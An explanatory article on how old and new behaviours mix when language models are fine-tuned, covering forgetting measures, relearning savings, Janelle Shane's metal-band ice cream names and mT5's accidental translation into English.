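# How old and new behaviours mix when a language model is fine-tuned on different data

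## What fine-tuning changes and how forgetting is measured

Language models are first pretrained on broad data, such as text from the whole web. Fine-tuning then continues the training for a much shorter time on a different dataset, usually a smaller or narrower one, to give the model a new task, style or body of facts. Here, "old data" means the text used in training before fine-tuning, and "new data" means the text used in fine-tuning. The model's behaviour changes over many small steps, and developers can save a copy of its weights, called a checkpoint, at any step. Checkpoints from the middle of fine-tuning often behave like neither the original model nor the final one. Some alternate between old and new behaviour, some blend the two in a single sentence, and some lack an ability that returns later in fine-tuning.

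### Scores, probabilities and a training step

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given context it computes one score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a number that the user sets when generating text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that, given the context "So long and thanks for", assigns probabilities of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. Each token therefore depends on both the prompt and the tokens already drawn.

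Temperature changes how often the less probable tokens appear. At T = 1 the four probabilities stay as they are. At T = 0.5 "all" rises to 0.58 and "that" drops to 0.02, while at T = 2 they are 0.35 and 0.15. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. These settings matter when looking for traces of an old behaviour. With the same model, a token with probability 0.08 turns up about once in twelve draws at T = 1, once in fifty at T = 0.5, and never under greedy decoding.

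Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. In a gradient step, the training program computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability, minus one if that token actually came next.

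Suppose that after "She poured herself a cup of" a model gives 0.6 to "tea", 0.3 to "coffee" and 0.1 to "cocoa", and that in the new data the next word is always "coffee". The loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. If gradient descent acted directly on the logits, a step of size 1 would lower the logit of "tea" by 0.6, raise that of "coffee" by 0.7 and lower that of "cocoa" by 0.1. Softmax would then give probabilities of 0.32, 0.59 and 0.09. The probability of "tea" would nearly halve, although the new data contain no mention of tea and no penalty for it, because the probabilities must sum to one and "coffee" has gained. Even if the step had raised only the logit of "coffee", "tea" would have fallen to 0.46, so an output can become less likely while its own logit stays the same.

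Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, reach the same result for a simplified model whose internal features stay fixed. In the first fine-tuning step, the signal for a continuation equals its probability in the new data minus its probability in the old data. A continuation that made up half of the old cases and none of the new ones gets a signal of −0.5, even though the training contains no rule against it.

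In a real network the logits do not move one by one. All contexts share the same weights, so a step on one context changes the predictions in others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, sets out a formula for this effect from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland (2024). After one step on an example (x, y), the log-probabilities for a different input x′ change by approximately

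Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

η is the step size, and G is the slope of the loss with respect to the logits of the training example, as in the tea case. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a weight change made for x moves the logits for x′. A accounts for the softmax by subtracting the probability-weighted average logit change over the vocabulary from each token's logit change, so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than that average. Fine-tuning preserves the old behaviour where K is close to zero, but where K is large it can change behaviour in contexts that the new data never contain. This is usually how a model loses abilities that nobody wanted to remove.

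### Two kinds of mixture

Fine-tuning can pass through checkpoints at which the old and new behaviours both have appreciable probability. Suppose a developer takes a model trained on weather reports, fine-tunes it on football reports, and tests checkpoints with the prompt "Saturday in Leeds:". One checkpoint might answer six times in ten with something like "light rain until noon, then sunny spells" and four times with something like "the home side won by two goals". This is mixing across outputs, because each answer is consistent in itself. Another checkpoint might produce "light rain until noon, then an equaliser from the left wing", which is mixing within an output.

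Sampling token by token can produce both pure outputs and blends of the old and new patterns, and which appears depends on how tightly the earlier tokens constrain the later ones. Suppose the first token is equally likely to belong to the old or the new pattern, and each of the next ten tokens keeps to its predecessor's pattern with probability 0.99. Then about 90% of outputs are pure. With a probability of 0.95, only about 60% are. In both cases, half of all tokens on average belong to the old pattern, so the two checkpoints can be distinguished only by examining individual outputs, not by counting old and new tokens over the whole sample. This is harder with real text because many words ("until", "then") fit either pattern, and somebody has to decide where a blend begins.

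### What the outputs reveal

The oldest measure of forgetting is accuracy on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) used it in the study that began this literature, which tested a connectionist network, the name at the time for a model made of simple connected units. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment. The network first learned the 17 sums of single digits that involve a 1, then trained only on the sums that involve a 2. Within one to five trials, its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of them right. People forget more gradually. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers who learned new partners for familiar nonsense syllables lost the old pairs only gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's sudden loss catastrophic interference.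 It is now usually called catastrophic forgetting, a term that covers any large loss of earlier abilities through training on new data.

Accuracy can make a steady decline look like a sudden collapse because it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. Under greedy decoding, the probability of a correct answer can fall from 0.9 to 0.51 without affecting accuracy, but a further fall to 0.49 can make the model answer incorrectly. Loss on old data reflects both falls. However, it rises whenever old outputs become less probable, even when fine-tuning was meant to cause this, so it counts an intended change in behaviour as lost knowledge.

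An ordinary loss on old data averages two abilities: producing the old patterns and using them when they appear in the context. Luo and colleagues test these separately. Their models learn an artificial grammar and are then fine-tuned on data that leave out some of its rules. One set of test sequences uses the deleted rules everywhere. In another, the token to predict and everything above it in the grammatical tree follow the remaining rules, and the deleted rules appear only in the rest of the context. A model with high loss on the first set and low loss on the second rarely produces the old patterns but can still use them when they are in its context.

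Sampling many outputs and counting the share that follows the old pattern shows what text a checkpoint produces, which accuracy and loss do not. The count is exact in an artificial grammar, where Luo and colleagues parse each generated sequence and record, at every level of the grammar, the fraction of nodes that use a deleted rule. In natural text, a human reader or a classifier has to identify the old pattern, and both make errors. Of the three measures, only sampling can distinguish mixing across outputs from mixing within an output, provided that the count tracks which tokens came from the same output. However, the share applies only to the prompts and temperature used, and sampling easily misses rare behaviours. An old behaviour that appears in 1% of outputs has a 37% chance of not appearing in a hundred samples.

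### Relearning as a test

Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied his own memory in the 1880s, had a way to detect memories that he could no longer recall: he learned the material again and noted how much sooner he finished. The time or training that a learner spares in this way goes by the name of savings. For a network,

savings = (steps from scratch − steps to relearn) / steps from scratch

If a model needed 400 steps to reach 95% accuracy the first time and needs 100 to get back to 95% after fine-tuning, its savings are (400 − 100) / 400 = 0.75. Zero savings means that the earlier training did not help, and negative savings means that the intervening training made the task harder to learn than it was for a fresh network.

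Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, applied this idea to the arithmetic network. They first reproduced the collapse by training the network on the sums with a 2. After one pass, it got an average of 8.6 out of 16 sums with a 1 right, and after five passes, 2.8. They then retrained it on the old sums mixed with new sums involving a 3. Accuracy on the old sums rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes and 97.5% after five.

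This fast return cannot all be memory of the ones, because the network did about as well on the threes over the same five passes. Presumably a network that has learned any sums already has some of what it needs for others. The better evidence of memory is that the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes over the first 25 passes. In a control run, a fresh network learned the two sets equally easily, so the earlier training is the likely cause of the difference. Using "steps from scratch" as the baseline in the formula above therefore overstates how much the network remembers. A fairer baseline is the number of steps a network already trained on something else needs to learn new material of equal difficulty.

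An experiment from two years earlier avoids this difficulty. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a network 100 associations between random ten-bit strings, then taught it 5 new ones without rehearsing the first 100. The new learning "blurred" the old. They then retrained the network on only part of the original set, 50 associations in one run and 10 in another. Early in retraining, the associations they had left out improved almost as much as the ones being rehearsed. Because the pairs were random, the rehearsed associations contained no information about the others, so what the network recovered must have remained in its weights.

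Hinton and Plaut mainly studied networks with a second, quickly decaying weight on every connection, but their explanation does not depend on that weight. Each association is spread over many connections, so retraining on a few associations pushes all the weights back towards their earlier values. For a simple network without intermediate units, they calculated that a small training step on one random association improves another by, on average, a quarter of what training on it directly would achieve. These gains add up across the rehearsed associations, so if 50 out of 100 are rehearsed, the other 50 should at first improve 0.94 times as much as the rehearsed ones. The same calculation gives 0.77 if only 10 are rehearsed. The effect weakens as retraining continues. The calculation treats the new learning as random noise in the weights, but fine-tuning on a narrow dataset may well push them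 in a consistent direction, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

French's later review reported that only some networks relearn quickly after a seemingly total loss, and that most discussions of catastrophic forgetting had come to include both exact recall and savings. Measuring savings alters the model, so the test has to run on a copy. The result also depends on the learning rate and on the accuracy required to count the material as relearned.

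### Looking inside the network

Researchers can look for old knowledge inside a model without retraining it or waiting for the knowledge to appear in the output. The network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and logits, may still carry the information that the old behaviour needs. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations, such as which language a sentence is in. If the probe succeeds, the information is present and a weighted sum of the activations can extract it, but the model may not use it. If the probe fails, the information may be missing or may be encoded in a more complex form.

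Another way to measure forgetting is to compare activations directly. Luo and colleagues take a sequence from the new data and replace one part with a synonym from the deleted rules, which leaves the correct continuation unchanged. They then measure the overlap between the activations for the two sequences. After pretraining, the overlap is close to 1 because the model represents synonyms alike. For a lower reference point, they measure the overlap when the replacement has a different meaning. If the overlap for synonyms falls towards this reference, the model has begun to represent the old expression as if it had a different meaning. Both sets of activations come from the same checkpoint. Comparing the same input across two checkpoints is riskier because the activations may have changed together with the layers that read them, and low similarity would then suggest a loss that has not happened.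 High similarity does not guarantee the old output either, because the last layer may have changed how it turns the same activations into logits.

These measures can disagree about the same checkpoint, and the disagreement helps show whether fine-tuning erased an old behaviour or left it stored but unexpressed. Behavioural forgetting means that the model no longer produces the old behaviour, and it can occur without representational forgetting, in which the model's activations no longer carry what the behaviour requires. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* that accuracy at a single moment of training cannot distinguish knowledge that is gone from knowledge that is merely hidden. The literature calls the hidden case spurious forgetting. If an old ability comes back by a route that could not have taught it afresh, it was still there, but failure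 to recover it does not prove that it is gone, because a better prompt or probe might have found it.

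## Metal bands and ice cream: mixed names from small text generators

### A network that first learned band names

Janelle Shane, an optics research scientist in Colorado, trains neural networks in her free time on lists of things such as Halloween costumes and horror film titles, according to CNN's *This quirky experiment highlights AI's biggest challenges* (2018). In May 2018 she published ice cream flavours from a network first trained on heavy metal band names. The flavours included "Silence Cherry" and "Chocolate Chocolate Blood".

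Shane's first account, "A.I. scream for ice cream" on her blog AI Weirdness, opens with an email from Anita Johnson, who taught coding at Kealing Middle School in Austin, Texas. Johnson's students had collected 1,600 existing flavours and trained a network on them. Shane had a much shorter list, and the band names had got into her network by accident. She thought the students' flavours were much better than hers. In *Ask An Ice Cream Professional*, Cohen, who owns an ice cream shop, quotes the two names above and a third, "Chocolate Sin", which Cohen thought was almost certainly on sale somewhere already.

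Shane's program, textgenrnn, makes this kind of accident easy. It predicts text one character at a time, so its tokens are letters, spaces and punctuation marks. The network is small. According to the *textgenrnn* documentation, it takes at most the previous 40 characters as input and passes them through two recurrent layers of 128 units each, which update a running summary of the text with every character. The network comes already trained on hundreds of thousands of Reddit posts, and fine-tuning changes all of its layers, according to the same documentation. To start with an untrained network, a user has to set new_model=True, as KDnuggets' *Generating Text with RNNs in 4 Lines of Code* (2018) notes. Otherwise, training continues from what the network has already learned.

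Shane later wrote that she had accidentally "mixed the dataset with metal bands", which could mean that she trained on one combined list. However, iconix (2018), a blogger who tried to repeat the effect a month later, understood from Shane that the network was trained first on band names alone and then on flavours. If so, the accident was a case of fine-tuning. For an earlier post, AI Weirdness' *Metal band names invented by neural network*, Shane had used a list of more than 100,000 bands. If she reused it, the bands outnumbered even the students' longer list of flavours by more than sixty to one.

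A week after the first account, in a second post on AI Weirdness, Shane combined bands and flavours on purpose and published five of the results: "Swirl of Hell", "Person Cream", "Dead Cherry", "Tear" and "Nightham Toffee". She does not say whether she trained on the two lists in sequence or together this time. "Swirl of Hell" and "Dead Cherry" seem to mix words typical of both lists within one name. "Nightham Toffee" may blend the two lists inside a single word, which is possible because the network writes letter by letter. "Tear" could be a band name, and "Person Cream" is odd but has nothing to do with metal.

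"Swirl of Hell" also suggests how such a blend can arise. Band names often have the form "something of something", and Shane's earlier metal network had produced "Dragonred of Blood". "Swirl" suggests ice cream, but "of" fits both kinds of name, so after "Swirl of" the network could continue with a word typical of either list.

### The same flavours without the bands

A sinister flavour is not always a trace of the metal bands, because a program trained only on ice cream flavours can produce one too. For her second post, Shane trained char-rnn, an older program on which textgenrnn is based, on the students' 1,600 flavours. Char-rnn starts from scratch each time, so no band names could have carried over. It still produced "Death Bean", "Blood Sundae", "Bloodie Chunk" and "Creme die", along with plausible flavours such as "Lime Cardamom" and "Smoked Butter".

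Shane found innocent explanations for some of these names. The students' list contained a flavour called "Death by Chocolate", and she attributed some of the others to blood oranges. "Candied Nose" has no such explanation, because the word "nose" was not in the list. A network that spells out words letter by letter can produce words it has never seen, and it cannot learn from a list of flavours which words would put customers off. Shane made a similar point at the end of the year in AI Weirdness' *10 things artificial intelligence did in 2018*, where she wrote that the network had learned the cadence of flavour names but not which words to avoid. A reader could not tell from the names alone that "Dead Cherry" came from a network trained on metal and "Death Bean" from one that was not.

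The comparison shows that sinister names can appear without metal data, but not how many more the metal data caused, because the two programs have different architectures and textgenrnn had also been trained on Reddit data. The students' own flavours are a somewhat better control because the class also used textgenrnn and added no bands. Cohen found their flavours "not at all metal" and quotes examples such as "Honey Vanilla Happy", "Sticky Crumple" and "Chocolate Finger". But the students' list was much longer than the one in Shane's first run, so the bands were not the only difference there either.

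A real test would be to fine-tune two copies of the same network on the same ice cream flavours, after training only one of them on metal bands, and count the sinister names in unselected samples from both. Suppose 4% of the names are sinister from the copy without band training and 12% from the other. If a name is equally likely to come from either copy, a sinister one has a 75% chance of coming from the metal-trained copy. One name would therefore prove little, but a few hundred from each copy would show the difference clearly. Shane's published names can't be used for this count because she picked her favourites from a larger output and was looking for funny names, which the sinister ones often are.

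### Song titles and paper titles

The iconix blogger, who was studying deep learning on an OpenAI scholarship that summer, also used textgenrnn. She wanted to combine song titles with titles of deep learning papers. When she trained the network on one list and then the other, as Shane had done by accident, it seemed to forget the first list immediately and produced only titles of the second kind. She called this catastrophic forgetting, which she took to mean complete erasure, but her samples show only behavioural forgetting, and she reports no test of relearning.

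She got better results by shuffling both lists into one file and training on them together. Even then, most titles clearly belonged to one kind, such as "Structural Model for Deep Learning for Parallel Problem Evolutional Recognition" or "Love Me Down (Manis Edit)". This is mixing across outputs, and it disappointed her because she was hoping for titles that blended the two kinds.

The most promising blends came at the start. After two epochs (two passes through the training data), her nine samples included "Flexing To The Study" and "Embedding feat. Cetya Readm". Nothing as good appeared again for a while, and she estimated that she drew well over 500 samples in total. She later called the early result misleadingly lucky, and it may have been. If 4% of titles were blends, nine samples would include two or more about one time in twenty. There is also reason to expect blends early on, because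 a briefly trained network has not yet learned to tell the two kinds of title apart.

Her final selection has 22 titles, and she admits that two of them are not mixed. The other 20 would be 4% of the 500 samples, but she chose only her favourites, so this is not a reliable estimate of how often blends occurred. She also says she did a good deal of "curating and editing".

### How context decides between the two kinds of mixing

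As with the weather and football reports, how often names mix old and new words depends largely on how strongly the first words determine the rest. If each word in a four-word name comes from the old list with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the name is entirely old with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 and entirely new with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.4096. About 59% of names are therefore mixed.

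Now suppose the first word comes from the old list with probability 0.2, and each later word comes from the same list as the first with probability 0.98. All three later words match the first word's list with probability 0.98³ = 0.941, so only about 6% of names are mixed. About 19% are purely old and 75% purely new. Old words make up 21% of all words, almost the same as before.

The two networks would also behave differently during fine-tuning, as old words become rarer. In the network that chooses each word independently, 87.5% of names are mixed when half of the words are old, and 18.5% when one in twenty is. In the other network, the mixed share stays at 6% as long as the probability of keeping to the source stays at 0.98. Its purely old names would become rarer, but hardly any names would be mixed at any stage. In a real network, that probability would also change during training.

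The share of mixed names also depends on the temperature. A probability of 0.98 corresponds to odds of 49 to 1. If the choice is between one old and one new word, a temperature of 2 reduces the odds to their square root, 7 to 1, and the probability to 0.875. The share of mixed names then rises from 6% to 33% with the same network weights. This fits the experience of iconix, who got more blends at higher temperatures.

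The probability of staying with the same source can also vary within a name. If it is 0.98 at two of the three steps and 0.6 at the third, 42% of names are mixed. In the titles that iconix selected, the source often changes at such a weak point. Nine of the 22 have a bracket, as in "Strong (feat. Salial Networks)" and "Learning Theory (Live Self Model)". Six contain the word "remix", and she remarks that the network made blends most reliably by adding it at the end. Many song titles end in a bracket or a remix credit, whatever their subject, so the network can easily add one to a paper title.

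A network learns to keep sources apart when doing so improves its predictions and the text contains cues to the source. In *RNN Metadata for Mimicking Author Style*, Gwern points to character-level networks trained on program code that could switch correctly between code and comments, probably because special symbols mark where a comment begins. Shakespeare and the Bible have no such markers, and Gwern expected a network trained on both together to write something halfway between them. The titles iconix used had no labels either, but the network still kept their sources apart, presumably because a few characters, such as "feat." or a colon after an invented acronym, are enough to identify the source.

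In experiments in 2015 and 2016, Gwern added the missing cue by writing the author's name before each passage. This did not work at first. A network with 747 units in each of two layers, trained on seven authors, produced something like a Victorian novel when given Shakespeare's name. In a later attempt with many more authors, the fantasy writer Robert Jordan's work made up a sixth of the text. Jordan's invented words then appeared under other authors' names, though much less often than under his own. Gwern eventually limited each author to one megabyte of text and used 2,500 units per layer. The training text had 31 author labels, although ten of the files behind them turned out to be failed downloads.

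This network did use the names. Gwern counts eight of the 13 passages in a long sample as successful imitations of the named author, four as mixed and one as a failure. Most of the mixed passages are largely in the right style but contain material from elsewhere. A passage in the manner of Montaigne discusses France and then brings in Nantucket, from Melville. Even one of the successes, an imitation of the Japanese writer Ryukishi07, mentions a Rand, the name of Jordan's hero. A reader judging the style of a whole passage can easily miss a single word from another source, so such counts probably understate mixing within outputs.

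Most of the settings that seemed to help iconix probably weaken the influence of earlier text on later text. Besides higher temperatures, she recommends:

- a shorter context, so that the network sees fewer of the preceding characters
- dropout, which in her description removes random parts of the text during training
- fewer epochs, before the network becomes too good at distinguishing songs from papers
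- predicting characters instead of whole words

She also advises using similar numbers of titles from each list and training on both together, which keeps either source from dominating. She reports no counts of blends under the different settings, so these are impressions from a week of trial and error.

The same reasoning may explain why Shane found blends after training in sequence and iconix did not. Band names and ice cream flavours are both short phrases, and at many points the text could continue as either one. Paper titles differ from song titles in length, vocabulary and punctuation. But similarity can also make blends less likely, because training on flavours changes the predictions for band names more when the network processes the two alike. The number of epochs and the sizes of the lists may have mattered as well. The two networks may even have behaved in much the same way. Shane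 published the names she liked best, while iconix described what she usually got, so a network that produced 95% pure flavours and 5% blends could have led to both reports.

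## Multilingual models fine-tuned on English: answers in the wrong language

"Nightham Toffee" may blend two sources within one word. A clearer case comes from mT5, a multilingual model that Google released in 2020. When the correct answer on a test was "хлоропласт", the Russian word for chloroplast, the model produced "chlorопласт", with the first five letters in Latin script and the rest in Cyrillic. Its pretraining data covered 101 languages, but its fine-tuning data for this task were all in English.

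### Accidental translation

Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) built mT5 in five sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They fine-tuned it on English questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and then tested it on XQuAD, a set of similar questions in other languages. The correct answer is always a stretch of text from the passage, but mT5 writes its answers token by token and can produce text that isn't in the passage.

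Xue and colleagues called an answer illegal if it did not occur in the passage exactly as written. Some illegal answers differed from the passage only in character encoding, such as an ordinary percent sign in place of a wide one. Others had a different grammatical ending, and native speakers judged the Arabic and Russian examples of these to be correct. The rest were accidental translations, in which the model put part or all of the answer into English. "Seis años" became "six years", and "Zweiten Weltkrieg" became "the Second World War", although the training had included no translated sentence pairs. More often, the model wrote only a token or two of English and then switched back to the right language, as in "New英格兰爱国者队" for the New England Patriots.

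The count of illegal answers therefore includes some good answers. The researchers read the answers and found accidental translation at every model size and in every language, but mostly in the two smallest models, where it affected at least half of the illegal answers in each language. In the largest model, most illegal answers in Thai, Chinese and Hindi were illegal only because of encoding differences.

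Xue and colleagues explain accidental translation by the same mechanism as in the tea and coffee example. When the fine-tuning data contains only English answers, other languages lose probability until English is the most likely answer to any question. The researchers did not measure these probabilities, and the partial translations only partly fit the explanation. If English had been the most likely language throughout, the model would have finished its answers in English too. English seems to have been the most likely mainly at the first token, where there is no earlier part of the answer to continue, and the passage then seems to have made its own language more likely again.

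To fix this, they mixed some of the original pretraining task, filling gaps in text from all 101 languages, into the English question answering, at a ratio of 1 to 100. They also sampled the languages more evenly. In pretraining, the probability of drawing a text from a language was proportional to the number of its texts raised to the power 0.3, and they lowered this exponent to 0.1. With this change, a language with a thousand times as many texts as another is drawn about twice as often instead of about eight times as often.

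This small addition cut illegal answers by more than 70% in the two smallest models, so accidental translation must have caused well over half of them, unless the added text also prevented other errors. Forcing the model to choose a stretch of the passage would have ruled out illegal answers altogether, but the researchers wanted a method that also worked for tasks such as summarisation, where nobody can list the permitted answers in advance.

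### Summaries from English examples

In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022) trained mT5 on English how-to guides and their summaries, then gave it guides in other languages to summarise in the language of the guide. They looked most closely at French, Vietnamese, Russian and Thai.

They compared full model tuning, which changes all the weights, with prompt tuning, which freezes the weights and trains only a short sequence of artificial tokens placed in front of the input. Each token is a list of numbers rather than a word, and training adjusts these numbers until the frozen model does the task. The standard prompt had 100 tokens.

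Vu and colleagues identified the language of each summary with cld3, a program that gives a confidence score for the language of a text. The table shows the average score, in per cent, that cld3 gave to the right language.

| Model size and method | French | Vietnamese | Russian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million, full tuning | 11.9 | 34.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 300 million, prompt tuning | 77.4 | 87.2 | 10.1 | 3.3 |
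| 13 billion, full tuning | 86.0 | 79.1 | 57.5 | 16.8 |
| 13 billion, prompt tuning | 95.9 | 96.4 | 84.4 | 75.5 |

The models kept to French and Vietnamese much better than to Russian and Thai. Vietnamese is unrelated to English but uses Latin letters, so script probably matters more than whether the languages are related, though four languages are too few to be sure. Larger models also generally did better. Thai under full tuning was an exception, with confidence peaking at 35.4 in the model with 1.2 billion parameters and falling to 16.8 in the largest. The largest model's Thai summaries still scored higher than the 1.2-billion model's on SP-ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

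The researchers saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps and reported the one that did best in the target language, so both methods look better here than they would with a fixed stopping point. They also measured the share of ASCII characters (unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation) in the largest model's Russian and Thai summaries throughout training. Under full tuning, this share was already above 60% at the first checkpoint. The model later recovered modestly, although its summaries remained poor. Since the fine-tuning data contained no Russian or Thai, some of the old ability must have survived the early collapse. Under prompt tuning, the amount of English in the summaries increased gradually during training.

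Longer prompts also made the largest model less likely to write its Thai summaries in Thai. Confidence that the summaries were in Thai was 99.3 with a single artificial token, 91.3 with ten and 75.5 with a hundred. Their SP-ROUGE score rose from 36.4 to 41.2 with ten tokens, then fell to 37.4 with a hundred. Training a longer prompt can improve the model's summarising, but it also makes the model more likely to write in English, and for Thai the second effect was larger between ten and a hundred tokens. English summaries were still improving at a hundred tokens, so a developer who tested only in English would have chosen a prompt that was too long for Thai.

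### Switching language in mid-sentence

Reading the summaries shows whether languages mix within a summary or only across summaries, which average confidence cannot show. Two members of the team, native speakers of Vietnamese and Hindi, read 50 summaries from each method in the largest model. After full tuning, the model often changed language within a sentence, sometimes several times. One Vietnamese summary contains "Mix giấm với nước" (mix vinegar with water), and a Hindi one begins "Go to a डेंटिस्ट", with the Hindi spelling of "dentist". Linguists call this code-switching when bilingual people do it. After prompt tuning, most summaries were entirely in the right language and a few were entirely in English.

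Full tuning therefore led mainly to mixing within outputs, and prompt tuning to mixing across outputs. Vu and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may depend on how strongly each token depends on the ones before it, as with the band names and song titles. Prompt tuning doesn't change the weights that normally keep a text in one language, so it may mostly affect which language the model starts in. Full tuning changes those weights and can make English more likely at any point in a sentence.

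The two kinds of mixture also affect the scores differently. In Hindi, full tuning scored 23.1 on average and prompt tuning 17.9. The prompt-tuned runs varied far more, though, and the worst of them had many more summaries entirely in English. In Vietnamese, prompt tuning scored higher, 38.0 against 34.0. The two methods seemed about equally good when the Vietnamese reader mentally translated the stray English words into Vietnamese. The fully tuned model had learned to summarise Vietnamese guides, and its lower score came mostly from the English words.

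Vu and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting under both prompt tuning and full tuning. But prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged, and removing the prompt restores the old behaviour exactly, so the model cannot have lost any knowledge and the forgetting is purely behavioural. The experiment can't show how much of the old ability remained under full tuning. A later section describes how Luo and colleagues examine that question with an English and French model they trained from scratch.

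### What the remedies gained and cost

Vu and colleagues also tried mixing in pretraining text, at shares between 1% and 50%, and 1% worked best. In the fully tuned model with 580 million parameters, adding text in the target language raised confidence from 0.7 to 73.5 for Russian and from 0.3 to 56.8 for Thai. The Russian summaries improved from 15.3 to 24.1 on SP-ROUGE, while the English ones stayed at about 40.

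With prompt tuning, mixing did make some summaries worse. In the same model, the Russian and Thai summaries improved, but English fell from 29.8 to 23.5. French fell from 23.8 to 20.3, even though more of the French summaries were now in French. A hundred artificial tokens have limited capacity, and learning to fill gaps in text may have used some that summarising needed. The paper reports that mixing made the right language more likely in all conditions, but its detailed results include exceptions. In the largest model, adding Russian text to prompt tuning lowered confidence for Russian from 84.4 to 72.3, with large differences between runs. Adding text in all the languages raised it to 89.7.

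Their other remedy, factorised prompts, splits the 100 tokens into 50 for the language and 50 for the task. The researchers first trained these halves together on seven simple text tasks in each of 18 languages, so that any language half could work with any task half. They then trained a new task half on English summaries while keeping the English half fixed. To summarise a Russian guide, they replaced the English half with the Russian one.

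In the model with 580 million parameters, this raised confidence for Russian from 24.5 to 64.5 and the summary score from 14.3 to 17.8. Confidence reached 48.5 even with the English half left in place, so more than half of the gain came from the preliminary training or the fixed language half, not from exchanging the halves. The method helped mainly where ordinary prompt tuning had failed badly. French summaries did not improve, and in the largest model factorised prompts lowered the English score from 43.4 to 40.8 without improving the scores in the other four languages.

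### Multilingual translation in 2025

mT5 had no training in following instructions, so nobody could simply ask it for a summary in Thai. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, compared models that take such requests with models made only for translation. The translation models, two sizes of M2M-124, read the desired language from a special token. The instruction-following models were two sizes of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3, and the largest had 8 billion parameters.

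The researchers fine-tuned the models on translation into and out of English. A small dataset had 117,000 sentence pairs between English and Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian or Chinese. A large one had 54 million pairs between English and Javanese, Malay or Tagalog. The researchers then tested the models on three kinds of translation that the fine-tuning data had left out. The first had a new source language, the second had a new target language, and the third used two languages that the data contained but never paired, as in German to Czech.

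Translating German to Czech is often the hardest of these tasks, although it sounds like the easiest. During fine-tuning, every German sentence was paired with an English translation, so the model can learn to answer German input in English and ignore what the user requested. It has no such association for a new source language. This explanation is more specific than that of Xue and colleagues, because the fine-tuning data did contain Czech output, but never after German input.

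Smaller models generally forgot more, and so did models fine-tuned on more data. The two datasets differ in languages and quality as well as size, so Liu and Niehues also drew samples of different sizes from the large one. With 12,000 sentences per language pair, performance on the untrained pairs hardly changed. With 120,000, it began to fall, especially for new target languages, and with 1.2 million the loss was severe. They conclude that how much a model forgets depends largely on its size relative to the amount of data.

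That ratio does not explain everything. Llama 3 was the largest model in the study, but fine-tuning on the small dataset still removed much of its ability to translate between two non-English languages. The share of these translations in the right language fell from 85.1% to 22.1%. When the researchers wrote the fine-tuning instructions in the target language instead of English, the share after fine-tuning was 82.0%. Translation quality also rose above the original model's, from 63.8 to 70.9 on COMET, an automatic score that tracks human judgements well. Instructions in the target language probably help because they always match the language of the answer, which makes them a better cue than the language of the source sentence.

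Liu and Niehues also conclude that the ability to follow instructions protects a model more than its architecture does. On the large dataset, M2M-124 lost almost all its ability to translate into Indonesian, the new target language, while a Qwen model of similar size lost much less. To find out why, they also fine-tuned the Qwen model with language tokens in place of written instructions. Its average COMET score for Indonesian was 64.0 before fine-tuning, 65.3 after fine-tuning with instructions and 60.9 after fine-tuning with tokens.

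So the form of the request matters. But with tokens, Qwen lost only about 3 points compared with the original model, whereas M2M-124 lost more than 10 even with extra training meant to prevent forgetting. Some other difference between the two models must also matter, and the experiment cannot rule out architecture or pretraining data. COMET can also be unreliable when a translation is in the wrong language. On BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, Qwen's average fell from 8.0 to 6.8 even with instructions.

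In 2022, Vu and colleagues expected other methods that train few parameters to share many of the benefits of prompt tuning. Liu and Niehues's study also casts doubt on this. They tested LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, and found about as much forgetting as with full fine-tuning. They had added these matrices throughout the network, so LoRA could change the computation at every layer. A short prompt has much less influence, which may have protected the other languages in the 2022 study more than freezing the weights did.

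### Language confusion in chat models

Since 2024, researchers have used the term language confusion for replies that are wholly or partly in a language the user did not want. How common it appears depends on whether words or replies are counted. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports both the share of words in the right script and the share of replies without a single wrong word. If each word independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, 99.9% of words are right, but 18% of 200-word replies contain at least one error. Comparing the two measures helps distinguish stray words from replies that are wholly in another language. One of the paper's settings does not count English as an error, because technical terms and abbreviations are often English in any language. That setting would miss any accidental translation into English.

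Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, counted replies with at least one character from an unintended script. On their translation test, unwanted Latin letters appeared in 0.35% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.67% from GPT-5-Chat and 5.07% from a large Qwen3 model. Errors that involve a change of script had therefore become rare in the leading systems of 2025, but the method cannot detect errors between languages that share a script, such as English words in a French reply.

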